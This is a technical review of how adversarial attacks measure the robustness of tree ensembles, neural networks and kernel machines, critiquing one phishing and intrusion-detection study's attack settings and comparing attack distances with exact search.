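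The models also differ in clean accuracy, 0.857 for the network and 0.981 for XGBoost, so counting only the accuracy lost to an attack favours the network. XGBoost lost 0.619 under Square Attack and the network lost 0.247 under FGSM, a difference of 0.372, whereas their accuracies under attack differ by 0.248. As a share of clean accuracy, the network keeps 71% under FGSM, while XGBoost keeps 67% under HopSkipJump and 37% under Square Attack. By this measure the network is slightly ahead even when XGBoost is tested with HopSkipJump. Testing only inputs that every model classifies correctly, as Kantchelian and colleagues did with their digits, would have removed this ambiguity.

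The forest has the highest phishing score under Square Attack, 0.793, but it may not be more robust than the network. Square Attack had only 150 queries per input, so it could have missed enough adversarial examples to overstate the forest's score by more than 0.183. If it did, and FGSM found nearly all the adversarial examples for the network, the forest would fall behind.

### Values that no real web page could have

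Part of XGBoost's weakness on the phishing data may come from inputs that could not occur. Rajhans and Khawarey say each phishing feature has two or three possible values. A feature that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so after rescaling, its two values are at least two standard deviations apart. A budget of 0.3 is too small to change one into the other, so any change to such a feature produces a value that could not occur.

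A tree may still change its output if its threshold is close to the original value. The training data cannot determine where between 0 and 1 the threshold should go, because no values fall there, and software packages place it differently. A threshold halfway between the two values is at least one standard deviation from each, beyond the attack's reach, but a tiny change can cross a threshold placed at one of the observed values. If the XGBoost and forest implementations placed their thresholds differently, that would help explain why Square Attack brought XGBoost to 0.362 and the forest only to 0.793. This is a conjecture because the study does not report the thresholds, though it could easily have listed them.

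The researchers acknowledge that their attacks break the rules that real features follow. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) avoids fractional values by changing features in discrete steps, each with a cost. It applies the same test, which doesn't depend on gradients, to logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. The median cost of evading detection was 2 for all four models, although their clean accuracies ranged from 0.927 to 0.965. These medians were too coarse to rank the models, and they describe a different budget from 0.3 standard deviations on every feature.

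### Why ZOO failed on XGBoost

On a tree, ZOO's slope estimate is zero unless its small step crosses a threshold. If a feature has 50 thresholds spread over four standard deviations, a step of 0.0001 crosses one for about one input in 800, and for the rest the estimate gives no direction in which to change the feature.

Rajhans and Khawarey write that the near-zero slopes reduce ZOO to random noise. A slope of exactly zero would leave the feature unchanged, since the sign of zero is zero. The study also found that the explanations of XGBoost's predictions changed. These explanations can change only when an input crosses a threshold, so some features did move. On the phishing data, these movements hardly ever changed the prediction, and the RI of 0.980 is almost the same as the clean accuracy of 0.981.

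ZOO worked somewhat better on the forest, which the researchers attribute to the smoother boundary that averaging produces. The forest's output is constant between thresholds, as XGBoost's is, but the forest can have many more thresholds. Its 200 trees of depth 12 have up to 4,095 splits each, or 819,000 in total, while XGBoost's 200 trees of depth 6 have up to 63 each, or 12,600 in total. Real trees usually have fewer splits, but a small step is still more likely to cross a threshold in the forest.

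To test whether ZOO had too few queries, Rajhans and Khawarey raised the share of features it sampled from 12% to 100%. XGBoost's RI on the phishing data stayed at 0.970, while the forest's fell from 0.957 to 0.926. In a second test, they raised the number of rounds from 20 to 200. XGBoost stayed at 0.920, and the forest fell from 0.843 to 0.820. This test apparently used 50 inputs, and a model that classifies 46 of 50 correctly at every budget scores 0.920. That would mean the attack caused no additional errors on XGBoost, even with ten times as many rounds.

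On UNSW-NB15, sampling more features did help, lowering XGBoost's RI from 0.964 to 0.852, but this is still far above the 0.299 that Square Attack reached. More rounds brought no steady improvement on this dataset either.

The researchers conclude that ZOO's failure is inherent to piecewise-constant surfaces. Their tests show that repeating the same small measurement does not help, but the researchers did not vary the step size $h$ or report its value. In the three-feature example, any $h$ above 0.2 would show that raising each feature helps the attack. A larger $h$ might have removed much of the difference, though it would not make ZOO reliable on trees, because some errors require several features to cross thresholds together. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that slope estimates from small steps fail on XGBoost.

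The difference between ZOO and Square Attack persisted when Rajhans and Khawarey repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which changed the training split, the models' starting conditions and the test sample. The mean RI difference for XGBoost ranged from 0.534 to 0.575 across the datasets, with standard deviations of at most 0.035. On the phishing data it was 0.575, below the 0.618 in the main run. ZOO's weakness is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of one sample, but the repeated runs don't measure how much Square Attack missed.

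This matters beyond one study because other researchers have relied on ZOO to attack trees. *An Adversarial Attack Analysis on Malicious Advertisement URL Detection Framework* (2022), for example, used it to test a random forest, AdaBoost, gradient boosting and XGBoost.

### Conflicting figures for the forest

For the forest on UNSW-NB15, the main table gives an RI of 0.806 under ZOO, but the text twice gives 0.949. A later table gives 0.809 for the same model before adversarial training, so the lower figure is more likely to be correct. HopSkipJump's RI on this forest was 0.844, so ZOO was the stronger attack only if the lower figure is correct.

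The discrepancy also affects Rajhans and Khawarey's suggestion that ZOO works better on forests with fewer features. They cite the fall from 0.949 with 43 features to 0.679 with the 10 features of NF-ToN-IoT, but the fall is less than half as large if it starts from 0.806. HIKARI-2021 is a clearer counterexample because it has 83 features and the lowest score for a forest under ZOO, 0.654. The number of features cannot be the main explanation unless something else about HIKARI-2021 more than offsets the effect of its many features.

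### More queries did not make a stronger attack

With the 48 phishing features, ZOO used 20 × 49 = 980 queries per input at each budget, more than six times the 150 used by Square Attack. Yet ZOO barely affected XGBoost, while Square Attack lowered the model's RI to 0.362. On HIKARI-2021, ZOO used 1,680 queries, more than eleven times as many as Square Attack.

Giving every attack the same query budget would therefore not test XGBoost equally hard with each, because attacks differ in how much useful information they get from a query on a particular model. ZOO uses nearly all its queries on changes too small to affect a tree, whereas each Square Attack query tests a complete candidate that could succeed.

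HopSkipJump had 8 rounds of 20 samples, or 160 queries, plus those it needed to find the boundary and choose its steps. This is similar to Square Attack's budget but very small for HopSkipJump. Chen and colleagues began with 100 samples per round, increased the number in later rounds, and allowed up to 25,000 queries per image. On one CIFAR-10 network, the median ℓ∞ distance of their adversarial examples was 0.023 after 1,000 queries and 0.005 after 20,000. Stopping at 1,000 queries would have made that network look more than four times as robust as it did after 20,000.

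By a rough calculation, 20 samples give a poor estimate of the best direction when there are 48 features. Even on a perfectly flat boundary, the average of 20 random directions, each weighted by whether it crosses the boundary, is typically about 60 degrees off. The error falls to about 40 degrees with 100 samples, or with 20 samples if there are only 10 features. The 10-feature case fits the result that HopSkipJump came close to Square Attack on NF-ToN-IoT. The stepped boundary of a tree ensemble makes the estimates even less useful.

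Rajhans and Khawarey likewise attribute HopSkipJump's weakness to a limited query budget in high dimensions, but the gap between HopSkipJump and Square Attack in their results does not closely follow the number of features. For XGBoost, the gap was 0.056 with 10 features, 0.507 with 43, 0.291 with 48 and 0.456 with 83. For the forest, it was 0.660 on UNSW-NB15 but only 0.012 on the phishing data, which has nearly the same number of features. On that UNSW-NB15 forest, HopSkipJump missed more than ZOO did on any XGBoost model in the main run, so an attack that avoids slope estimates can still badly overstate a tree ensemble's robustness.

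Square Attack is the strongest of the three in every comparison, and the researchers recommend it as the main test for tree ensembles. The recommendation is sensible for small query budgets. But Square Attack's default is 10,000 queries, more than 60 times the limit here, and the study did not test whether more queries would lower the scores further. Attacks built for trees, which read the thresholds directly, would have been another check.

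### Did training on adversarial examples help?

Rajhans and Khawarey also retrained the tree ensembles after expanding the training set by a quarter with copies of examples altered by Square Attack at ε = 0.3. On the phishing data, XGBoost's RI under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Its RI under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928.

The two attacks therefore give conflicting results on whether the defence worked. The apparent drop in XGBoost's robustness to ZOO after adversarial training more likely reflects a more effective attack than a weaker model. Retraining probably changed the thresholds so that some of ZOO's small steps now crossed them. The same thing can happen whenever a change to a model also changes how well an attack works on it.

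The gain under Square Attack needs a similar check, because the model was trained on the same kind of change that the test used. Square Attack moves every feature by the full ε, so the retrained model might handle those extreme changes and still fail on smaller ones. The results for XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 are more reassuring, because the RI rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which the training had not used. The forest on the phishing data became slightly worse under all three attacks.

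### The step size that made PGD weaker than FGSM

The network scored higher under PGD than under FGSM on both datasets because PGD's ten steps of 0.01 were too small to use the larger budgets in full. Rajhans and Khawarey tried five step sizes, and each increase made PGD stronger.

| Attack on the network | Furthest a feature can move without the budget | RI on UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
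| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | 0.30 at the largest budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes FGSM only when its ten steps can cover the largest budget, 0.30. The researchers blame the projection instead, partly because of an arithmetic error. They write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.30, and conclude that PGD has its full strength at large budgets but not at small ones. The steps actually add up to 0.10, which reverses the conclusion. They also call 0.01 the conventional step size, defined as the largest budget divided by the number of steps, but 0.30 divided by 10 is 0.03.

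Their earlier paper on the network alone provides a way to test the arithmetic. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) used the same ten steps of 0.01 on phishing data. The network's clean accuracy was about 0.91, and at ε = 0.3 it was 0.30 under FGSM but still about 0.72 under PGD. If PGD stopped making progress at 0.10, accuracy should have fallen from 0.91 to 0.72 over the first third of the range and then stayed level. Assuming a straight-line fall, the average would be

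$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \frac{0.91 + 0.72}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.72 \approx 0.75.$$

Rajhans and Khawarey report an RI of 0.76 next to the accuracy curve and 0.72 in a later table. Both are close to the prediction, so the result doesn't need an explanation specific to tabular data. They had already blamed the projection and interpreted the flat PGD curve as evidence of stability.

For future work they recommend steps of ε/10, adjusted to each budget. This is better than a fixed 0.01, but ten such steps leave no room for correction. Starting from the original input, a feature reaches the edge of the budget only if its slope has the same sign at all ten steps. If every feature does this, PGD ends exactly where FGSM would. Raj and colleagues used forty steps of ε/4, which can reach the edge in four steps and leave 36 for improvement.

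### Would a query attack on the network have been redundant?

Rajhans and Khawarey chose not to run ZOO, HopSkipJump or Square Attack on the network. They argue that gradient attacks are "strictly stronger" when gradients are available, and that withholding gradients from an attacker who could use them would be artificial.

The argument is correct in principle, because an attacker with access to the gradients can also query the model, so the additional access never makes the best possible attack weaker. But a particular gradient attack with particular settings is not necessarily stronger than a particular query attack. The study's own PGD attack had full access to the gradients and was still weaker than a single FGSM step.

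On image classifiers, too, query attacks can succeed where gradient attacks fail. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack sometimes succeeded more often than gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, and Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to break a defence that had withstood gradient attacks. For this reason, AutoAttack, which Rajhans and Khawarey cite, runs Square Attack after its three gradient attacks. A query attack on the phishing data would have taken little compute, since 150 queries for each of 300 inputs at nine budgets come to 405,000 evaluations of a network with about 5,000 weights.

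In security, an attacker often cannot see inside the detector, so a company choosing between XGBoost and a neural network may want to know which one better resists someone who sees only its scores. Running Square Attack on both models would test this, even if FGSM is stronger on the network. The published figures instead compare an attacker who can see the network's gradients with one who can see only XGBoost's scores.

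Using Square Attack on every model would still not make the attack gaps equal, since it may suit XGBoost better than a ReLU network. To measure worst-case robustness, an input to the network should count as robust only if it survives FGSM, PGD with steps of 0.05 or more, and Square Attack. For the tree ensembles, an input should have to survive all three query attacks, with a larger budget for Square Attack. Because the network appears more robust than XGBoost on the phishing data, only additional attacks on the network could change the order, and the study did not run them.

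## How far attacks on tree ensembles fall short of the exact answer

Square Attack was the strongest of the three attacks Rajhans and Khawarey ran on trees, but they did not compute exact distances, so nobody knows how much it missed. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared several other attacks with Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program, which finds the exact distance, on the same ensembles. On boosted trees trained on all ten MNIST digits, HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were on average more than eight times as far from the original images as the nearest ones. Those found by Zhang and colleagues' own attack, which uses the trees' thresholds and leaves, were about twice as far as the nearest. Their attack took a quarter of a second per image, while exact search took more than six minutes.

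### Changing one leaf at a time

Small steps often leave a tree ensemble's output unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues search over leaves instead. An input's leaf tuple is the list of leaves it reaches, one in each tree. With $K$ trees of $N$ leaves each, there are $N^K$ possible lists, but no input can reach most of them, for example because they require a feature to be both below 1 and above 2. A tuple is valid only if the boxes of its $K$ leaves share a region. If every two of the boxes overlap, they all share a region, so it is enough to check them in pairs.

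Every input in that region gets the same output, so the attack needs only the point there closest to the original input. Each feature keeps its original value if that value lies inside the region, and otherwise moves to the nearest edge.

1. The attack draws 20 random misclassified points and moves each towards the original by repeated halving. It searches from these points and keeps the best result.
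2. It identifies the trees whose boxes stop the current point from moving closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues prove that changing one leaf in any other tree cannot reduce the distance.
3. For each of these trees, it finds the other leaves whose boxes overlap the region shared by all the remaining trees. Each such leaf gives a valid tuple that differs from the current one in a single tree.
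4. It computes each new tuple's score by subtracting the old leaf's value and adding the new one. Among the tuples that are still misclassified, it moves to the one closest to the original input.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no such move reduces the distance. It then shifts a few features at random and continues if this leads to a closer adversarial example within 300 tries.

Suppose an ensemble has three trees, each testing a different feature. Tree A outputs +1 if the first feature rises by more than 0.2 and −1 otherwise, and tree B does the same for the second feature. Tree C outputs +3 if the third feature rises by more than 0.5 and −1 otherwise. The original input scores −3, and the class changes when the score rises above zero.

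If the search starts with all three features raised by 0.6, the score is 5. The closest point with the same leaves raises them by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 (plus a tiny margin), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.57. The attack then switches tree C back to its original leaf, which leaves a score of 1 and reduces the distance to 0.28. It chooses C because switching A or B back instead would reduce the distance only to 0.54. It stops there because switching A or B back as well would correct the error. The final distance of 0.28 is the minimal distance.

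A different start gives a worse answer. If the search starts with only the third feature raised, it stops at a distance of 0.5, because switching C back makes the classification correct again and switching A or B only adds distance. Reaching the best solution from there requires changing three leaves at once. The random starts and shifts make such failures less common, but the distance the search finds is still an upper bound.

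Zhang and colleagues also tried moving one feature at a time across its nearest threshold. On MNIST, this gave an average ℓ2 distance of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for changing one leaf without the random shifts. The distances differ because reaching a new leaf often requires changing several features together. Letting the other trees' leaves change as well lowered the distance to 0.081, but the search took 2.37 seconds per image instead of 0.105.

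### Attack distances and exact distances

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with three that use only the ensemble's outputs. Two are label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and SignOPT. SignOPT looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, using binary search to measure the distance in each direction it tries. The third, Cube, is a score-based attack that works much like Square Attack. It moves a few randomly chosen features to the edge of the budget and keeps the change if the score moves towards an error.

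The table gives average ℓ∞ distances for ordinary boosted trees, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. The ratio to the exact distance is in brackets, and times are per input. For multiclass datasets, the number of trees includes only those for the two classes involved in an attack.

| Dataset | Trees, depth | Exact search | Leaf-tuple attack | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
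| Breast cancer | 4, 6 | 0.222; 0.01 s | 0.235 (1.06); 0.001 s | 0.530 (2.39); 0.23 s | 0.256 (1.15); 0.07 s | 0.258 (1.16); 0.31 s |
| Diabetes | 20, 5 | 0.056; 0.08 s | 0.059 (1.05); 0.002 s | 0.080 (1.43); 0.24 s | 0.078 (1.39); 0.07 s | 0.083 (1.48); 0.34 s |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 1,000, 4 | 0.065; 28.7 s | 0.097 (1.49); 0.22 s | 0.143 (2.20); 2.4 s | 0.277 (4.26); 1.2 s | 0.480 (7.38); 2.7 s |
| MNIST, ten digits | 400, 8 | 0.014; 375 s | 0.029 (2.07); 0.24 s | 0.056 (4.00); 4.4 s | 0.117 (8.36); 28.7 s | 0.195 (13.9); 3.7 s |
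| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 400, 8 | 0.013; 15 min | 0.028 (2.15); 0.37 s | 0.038 (2.92); 5.5 s | 0.065 (5.00); 1.8 s | 0.155 (11.9); 4.4 s |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 160, 8 | 0.028; 10 min | 0.032 (1.14); 0.04 s | 0.036 (1.29); 0.96 s | 0.074 (2.64); 0.21 s | 0.047 (1.68); 0.51 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300, 8 | 0.004; 52 min | 0.004 (1.00); 0.04 s | 0.005 (1.25); 0.86 s | 0.012 (3.00); 0.16 s | 0.009 (2.25); 0.47 s |

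The ratios for the last four datasets are approximate because exact search was so slow that Zhang and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, compared with 500 for the attacks. The HIGGS distances are also so small that rounding affects the ratio. HopSkipJump's running time fluctuated, and for the ten-digit task it is 28.7 seconds in the paper's table but 1.8 seconds in its text.

The label-only attacks came close to the exact distance on the two small medical datasets, but on images their distances were 4 to 14 times the exact one. The image tasks have both more features and larger ensembles, so the results don't show how much each contributes to the gap. SignOPT did far worse in ℓ1. On the ten-digit task, its average distance was 22.8, about 110 times the exact average of 0.207.

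Cube's ratios, which range from 1.25 to 4, are the closest available guide to how much Square Attack may miss on trees. They suggest Rajhans and Khawarey's lowest scores could still be well above the true values.

### From a distance ratio to an accuracy

Suppose an attack's distance is always $r$ times the minimal distance. An input then survives the attack at budget ε whenever its minimal distance is above $\varepsilon/r$. The measured robust accuracy $M$ at ε therefore equals the true robust accuracy $R$ at a smaller budget:

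$$M(\varepsilon) = R(\varepsilon/r), \qquad G(\varepsilon) = R(\varepsilon/r) - R(\varepsilon),$$

where $G$ is the attack gap. An attack that overestimates distances fourfold gives the accuracy that a perfect attack would give with a quarter of the budget.

Turning the ratios for the "2 or 6" task into accuracies also requires knowing how the exact distances vary around their average of 0.065. For illustration, suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.13 and the ensemble classifies every unaltered image correctly. Then $R(\varepsilon) = 1 - \varepsilon/0.13$ up to a budget of 0.13, and the results at ε = 0.1 are as follows.

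| Attack | $r$ | $0.1/r$ | Measured robust accuracy | Attack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 1 | 0.100 | 23% | 0 points |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 1.49 | 0.067 | 48% | 25 points |
| Cube | 2.20 | 0.045 | 65% | 42 points |
| HopSkipJump | 4.26 | 0.023 | 82% | 59 points |
| SignOPT | 7.38 | 0.014 | 90% | 67 points |

A neural network with a true robust accuracy of 60% would be far more robust than these trees. But a study that used HopSkipJump on the trees would report their robust accuracy as 22 points higher than the network's, even if its attack on the network were perfect. The leaf-tuple attack has a modest ratio of 1.49, but it would still make the trees' robust accuracy look twice as high as it is.

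The gap depends heavily on the budget. At ε = 0.01, HopSkipJump's gap would be only about 6 points, because nearly all the images are robust at that budget. Above about ε = 0.55, the gap would be zero, because the attack would succeed on every image. These percentages depend on the assumed spread. For any spread, if the average minimal distance is 0.065, at most 65% of the images can have a minimal distance of 0.1 or more.

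The formula applies to attacks designed to minimise distance. An attack designed to find any error within a fixed budget can succeed on every vulnerable input and still return examples far from the originals.

### Boosted trees against random forests

An attack can fall further short of the exact answer on one kind of tree ensemble than on another. Zhang and colleagues also trained random forests and ran exact search, Cube and their own attack on them. For the "2 or 6" task, both kinds of ensemble have 1,000 trees of depth 4.

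| Average ℓ∞ distance | Boosted trees, 2 or 6 | Random forest, 2 or 6 | Boosted trees, Fashion-MNIST | Random forest, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Exact search | 0.065 | 0.121 | 0.013 | 0.032 |

The Cube attack makes the boosted trees look slightly more robust than the forest on both datasets. Exact search reverses the order, with the forest's minimal distance nearly twice as large as the boosted trees' on the digits and about two and a half times as large on the clothing images. Cube came within 13% of the exact distance on the forests but overestimated the boosted trees' distance by a factor of 2.2 on the digits and 2.9 on the clothing images.

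The forests were tested on 100 inputs and the boosted trees on 50 or 500, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. The leaf-tuple attack gives the correct ranking on both datasets, although it too misses more on the boosted trees. Neither attack needs a gradient, and both ran on both models, so using the same attack on two tree ensembles can still rank them wrongly.

### How much did robust training help?

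The same problem affects tests of defences. In 2019, Chen and colleagues changed how decision trees choose their splits to make them more robust. An ordinary tree picks the threshold that best separates the classes in the training data. Their method assumes that an attacker can move any training example within ε of the threshold to the other side, and picks the threshold that works best in the worst case. Checking every combination of moves would take too long, so for boosted trees the method checks four: no example moves, all move left, all move right, or all swap sides.

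They tested the results with a label-only attack, a predecessor of SignOPT, and with exact search on two-class models that were small enough. The table gives the average ℓ∞ distance from the label-only attack first, then the one from exact search.

| Dataset | Ordinary trees | Robust trees | Improvement, query attack | Improvement, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.168 / 0.064 | 0.406 / 0.315 | 2.42× | 4.92× |
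| cod-rna | 0.053 / 0.034 | 0.062 / 0.054 | 1.16× | 1.59× |
| Breast cancer | 0.215 / 0.201 | 0.411 / 0.406 | 1.91× | 2.02× |
| Diabetes | 0.060 / 0.047 | 0.139 / 0.114 | 2.32× | 2.42× |
| ijcnn1 | 0.047 / 0.031 | 0.054 / 0.037 | 1.15× | 1.19× |

Robust training helped on all five datasets, but the query attack showed too small an improvement each time. On the digits, the distances it found were too large by a factor of 2.6 for the ordinary trees but only 1.3 for the robust ones. Chen and colleagues describe the attack's distances as comparable to the exact ones, which is true for the breast-cancer data but not for the ordinary digit model.

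Zhang and colleagues' results on robust trees show the same pattern. On the "2 or 6" task, robust training raised the average distance by a factor of 1.7 when measured with HopSkipJump and 1.2 with SignOPT, but 4.8 with exact search. A likely reason is that ordinary trees have many thresholds very close to the data, and the nearest adversarial example crosses a particular combination of them that a query attack rarely finds. Robust training removes many of these combinations, so the attack overestimates the distance by a smaller factor.

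The choice of test inputs can matter as much as the attack. In Zhang and colleagues' supplementary comparison on ijcnn1, which uses 500 inputs for each model, the exact average is 0.031 for the ordinary trees and 0.036 for the robust trees, in agreement with Chen and colleagues' figures. Zhang and colleagues' main results use 500 inputs for the ordinary trees but 1,000 for the robust trees, and the averages are 0.031 and 0.022, which makes the robust training seem harmful.

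### Giving a tree a gradient

Another approach is to make the trees differentiable so that ordinary gradient attacks can run on them. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replaced each yes-or-no split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For a split on feature $j$ at threshold $v$, an input takes the "above" branch with weight

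$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_j - v)/(\tau\sigma_j)}},$$

and the other branch with weight $1 - q(x)$. Here $\sigma_j$ is the feature's standard deviation and τ is the temperature. A leaf's weight is the product of the weights along its path, and the smoothed tree outputs the weighted sum of all its leaf values.

At a low temperature the sigmoid is almost a step, so the smoothed model closely matches the original, but its slope is nearly zero except right beside a threshold. Raising the temperature enough gives a useful slope everywhere, but the smoothed model then no longer closely matches the original.

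A tree with two splits shows both problems. Suppose it outputs class 0 when a feature is between 0.48 and 0.52, and class 1 otherwise. Suppose also that the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the input is 0.51.

| Temperature τ | Smoothed weight of class 0 at 0.51 | Slope of that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | −0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.70 | −15 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

With τ = 0.01, the slope is steep and correctly indicates that raising the input is the quickest way to an error. With τ = 0.001, the slope is about 300 times smaller. With τ = 0.1, the smoothed model already predicts class 1, so an attack on it would count as successful without changing the input, even though the original tree is still right. An attacker therefore has to test every adversarial example on the original trees and count only the ones those trees misclassify. This is in effect a transfer attack, with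 the smoothed model as the surrogate. Unlike the neural network that Raj and colleagues used against their forest, this surrogate is built from the target's own thresholds.

Castiglione and colleagues tested the attack on random forests and XGBoost models for three small datasets. The best temperature was 0.052 on German credit data, 0.105 on salary data and 0.026 on breast-cancer data, so one setting would not have tested all the models equally well. They measured attack budgets in percentiles, so ε = 0.2 lets a feature move past 20% of its values in the training data.

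On the credit data at this budget, the smoothed attack lowered XGBoost's accuracy from 75.3% to 42.3%. Random perturbations lowered it only to 72.9%. NES, which estimates slopes from the model's scores at random nearby points, lowered it to 41.5%, and GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, lowered it to 25.4%. The smoothed attack therefore fell at least 16.9 points short of the exact answer. In a separate test, adding random noise to one feature at a time, which helps the search leave flat areas, lowered accuracy from 42.5% to 36.3%. On the salary data at the same budget, the three attacks were about equally strong, each leaving XGBoost with less than 1% accuracy.

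The method's main advantage is speed. On XGBoost and the credit data, it took 0.33 seconds, compared with 1.49 for NES and 89.7 for GenAttack. Castiglione and colleagues claim that the full version is more than ten times faster than NES, but in their timings it is at most about five times faster. A variant that follows one randomly chosen path per tree is more than ten times faster than NES on the salary data. They did not run exact search or the leaf-tuple attack, so the method's gap to the exact answer is unknown.

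### Reusing what earlier attacks found

Testing a model means attacking hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the same features tend to matter for all of them. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) computed 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets and found that fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

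Their method uses up to 500 inputs to find the features that adversarial examples change most often, then holds all the others fixed. Once a feature is fixed, the result of every split on it is known, so the method can delete the branch that the input cannot reach, which makes the ensemble smaller and faster to search. Any adversarial example found on the smaller ensemble also works on the full one, but a failed search doesn't prove that the full ensemble has none, because an attacker might need to change one of the fixed features.

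Cascioli and colleagues applied this to exact search and to Veritas, a faster method that looks for compatible leaves using an estimate of how far each choice could move the score. Searching only the reduced ensembles was 9 times faster on average and up to 36 times faster. The reduced search missed an existing adversarial example on 7.5% of inputs on average and 17.1% at worst. These figures exclude searches that ran out of time. In the worst case, a random forest on vehicle data, the reduced search found an adversarial example for only 67% of the inputs where the full search found one.

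A mixed version searches the full ensemble whenever the reduced search fails, so it finds an adversarial example whenever the full search can. Measured robust accuracy at a fixed budget is therefore the same as with the full search. The mixed version was on average 4 times faster than the full search, and up to 21 times faster.

The mixed version's distances can be too large because it keeps the first adversarial example it finds, even if a closer one requires changing a fixed feature. With exact search on XGBoost, the average distance rose from 0.006 to 0.020 on MNIST and from 0.018 to 0.038 on Covtype. Reporting the larger distances as exact would make the trees look two or three times as robust as they are.

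Veritas shows how different the two goals can be. It looks for the most confident error within the budget, so on the same MNIST task its examples averaged 0.289 from the originals, close to the limit of 0.3. In Cascioli and colleagues' comparison, it still matched the leaf-tuple attack's success rate and ran 25 to 60 times faster. On MNIST, it attacked 10,000 inputs in 48 seconds, while the leaf-tuple attack took 48 minutes.

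### What exact search can handle

Exact answers are now routine for moderate ensembles. On one desktop processor, with 50 XGBoost trees of depth up to 6, Cascioli and colleagues ran a full exact search on 10,000 inputs in 10 minutes for Covtype, 24 minutes for MNIST and 3.3 hours for HIGGS. On a fourth dataset, also from particle physics, the search reached a six-hour limit with 43% of the inputs untested. They had to cut their random forests to 25 trees to make exact search practical.

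*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verifying robust accuracy at a fixed budget took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. The time depended mostly on the dataset and grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees were easier to verify than random forests, but the models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the training method may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on the ten-digit task, where exact search took 21 seconds per image on a forest and 375 on boosted trees of the same size. Cascioli and colleagues' forests were slower to search and had trees of depth 10, with up to 1,024 leaves each instead of 64.

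When exact search is too slow, a lower bound can show how far an attack's result might be from the exact answer. On the "2 or 6" task, a verification method gave an average lower bound of 0.053 in 1.3 seconds per image, and the leaf-tuple attack gave an upper bound of 0.097 in 0.2 seconds. The exact average, 0.065, took 28.7 seconds. The two bounds are enough to rank these trees against any model whose average distance is below 0.053 or above 0.097.

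Exact search takes a fraction of a second per input on some ensembles and minutes on others. Rajhans and Khawarey's XGBoost models, with 200 trees of depth up to 6, fall between the two. If exact search took 375 seconds per input, as it did on the ten-digit task, 300 test inputs would take about 31 hours. The leaf-tuple attack, at its speed on the same task, would take little more than a minute for all 300, so a study of this size could have run it on every input and used exact search on a sample.

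## Kernel machines and neural networks: when gradients exist but mislead

Gradient attacks fail on tree ensembles because the gradient is zero. Kernel machines have a non-zero gradient at almost every input, but an attack that follows it can still miss adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that kernel machines kept more accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained neural networks on most of the image data they tested. In their results, a related model kept 71% accuracy under a gradient attack but only 8% under an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs.

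### Kernel machines and random features

A kernel machine classifies an input by comparing it with the training examples. Its score for a class is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a training example, $\alpha_i$ is a learned weight and the kernel $K$ measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel is $\exp(-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ and the Laplacian kernel is $\exp(-\|x-z\|/\sigma)$. The length scale σ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With σ = 1, the Gaussian kernel gives a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. The RBF-SVM that appeared hardest to fool in Kantchelian and colleagues' study of digits is a Gaussian kernel machine.

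Kernel ridge regression learns the weights by minimising the squared error, kernel logistic regression by minimising the cross-entropy loss that most neural networks use, and a support vector machine by penalising examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

Comparing each input with every training example is slow on large datasets. A random feature classifier approximates the kernel with many random waves, such as $\cos(w \cdot x + b)$, and trains a linear classifier on their values. The frequencies $w$ follow a normal distribution for the Gaussian kernel and a Cauchy distribution for the Laplacian kernel. The Cauchy distribution produces a few very large frequencies.

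### How the study chose and attacked its models

Yadav and colleagues worked mainly with three ten-class sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). They also used photographs of house numbers (SVHN), five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10 and three tabular datasets. The networks were a fully connected network, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger one).

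For each kind of model, they searched over settings such as the length scale and kept the version with the highest clean accuracy on validation data. This rule stops researchers from picking the kernel machine that does best under attack. The one exception was an adversarially trained kernel logistic regression, whose length scale they chose partly for robustness.

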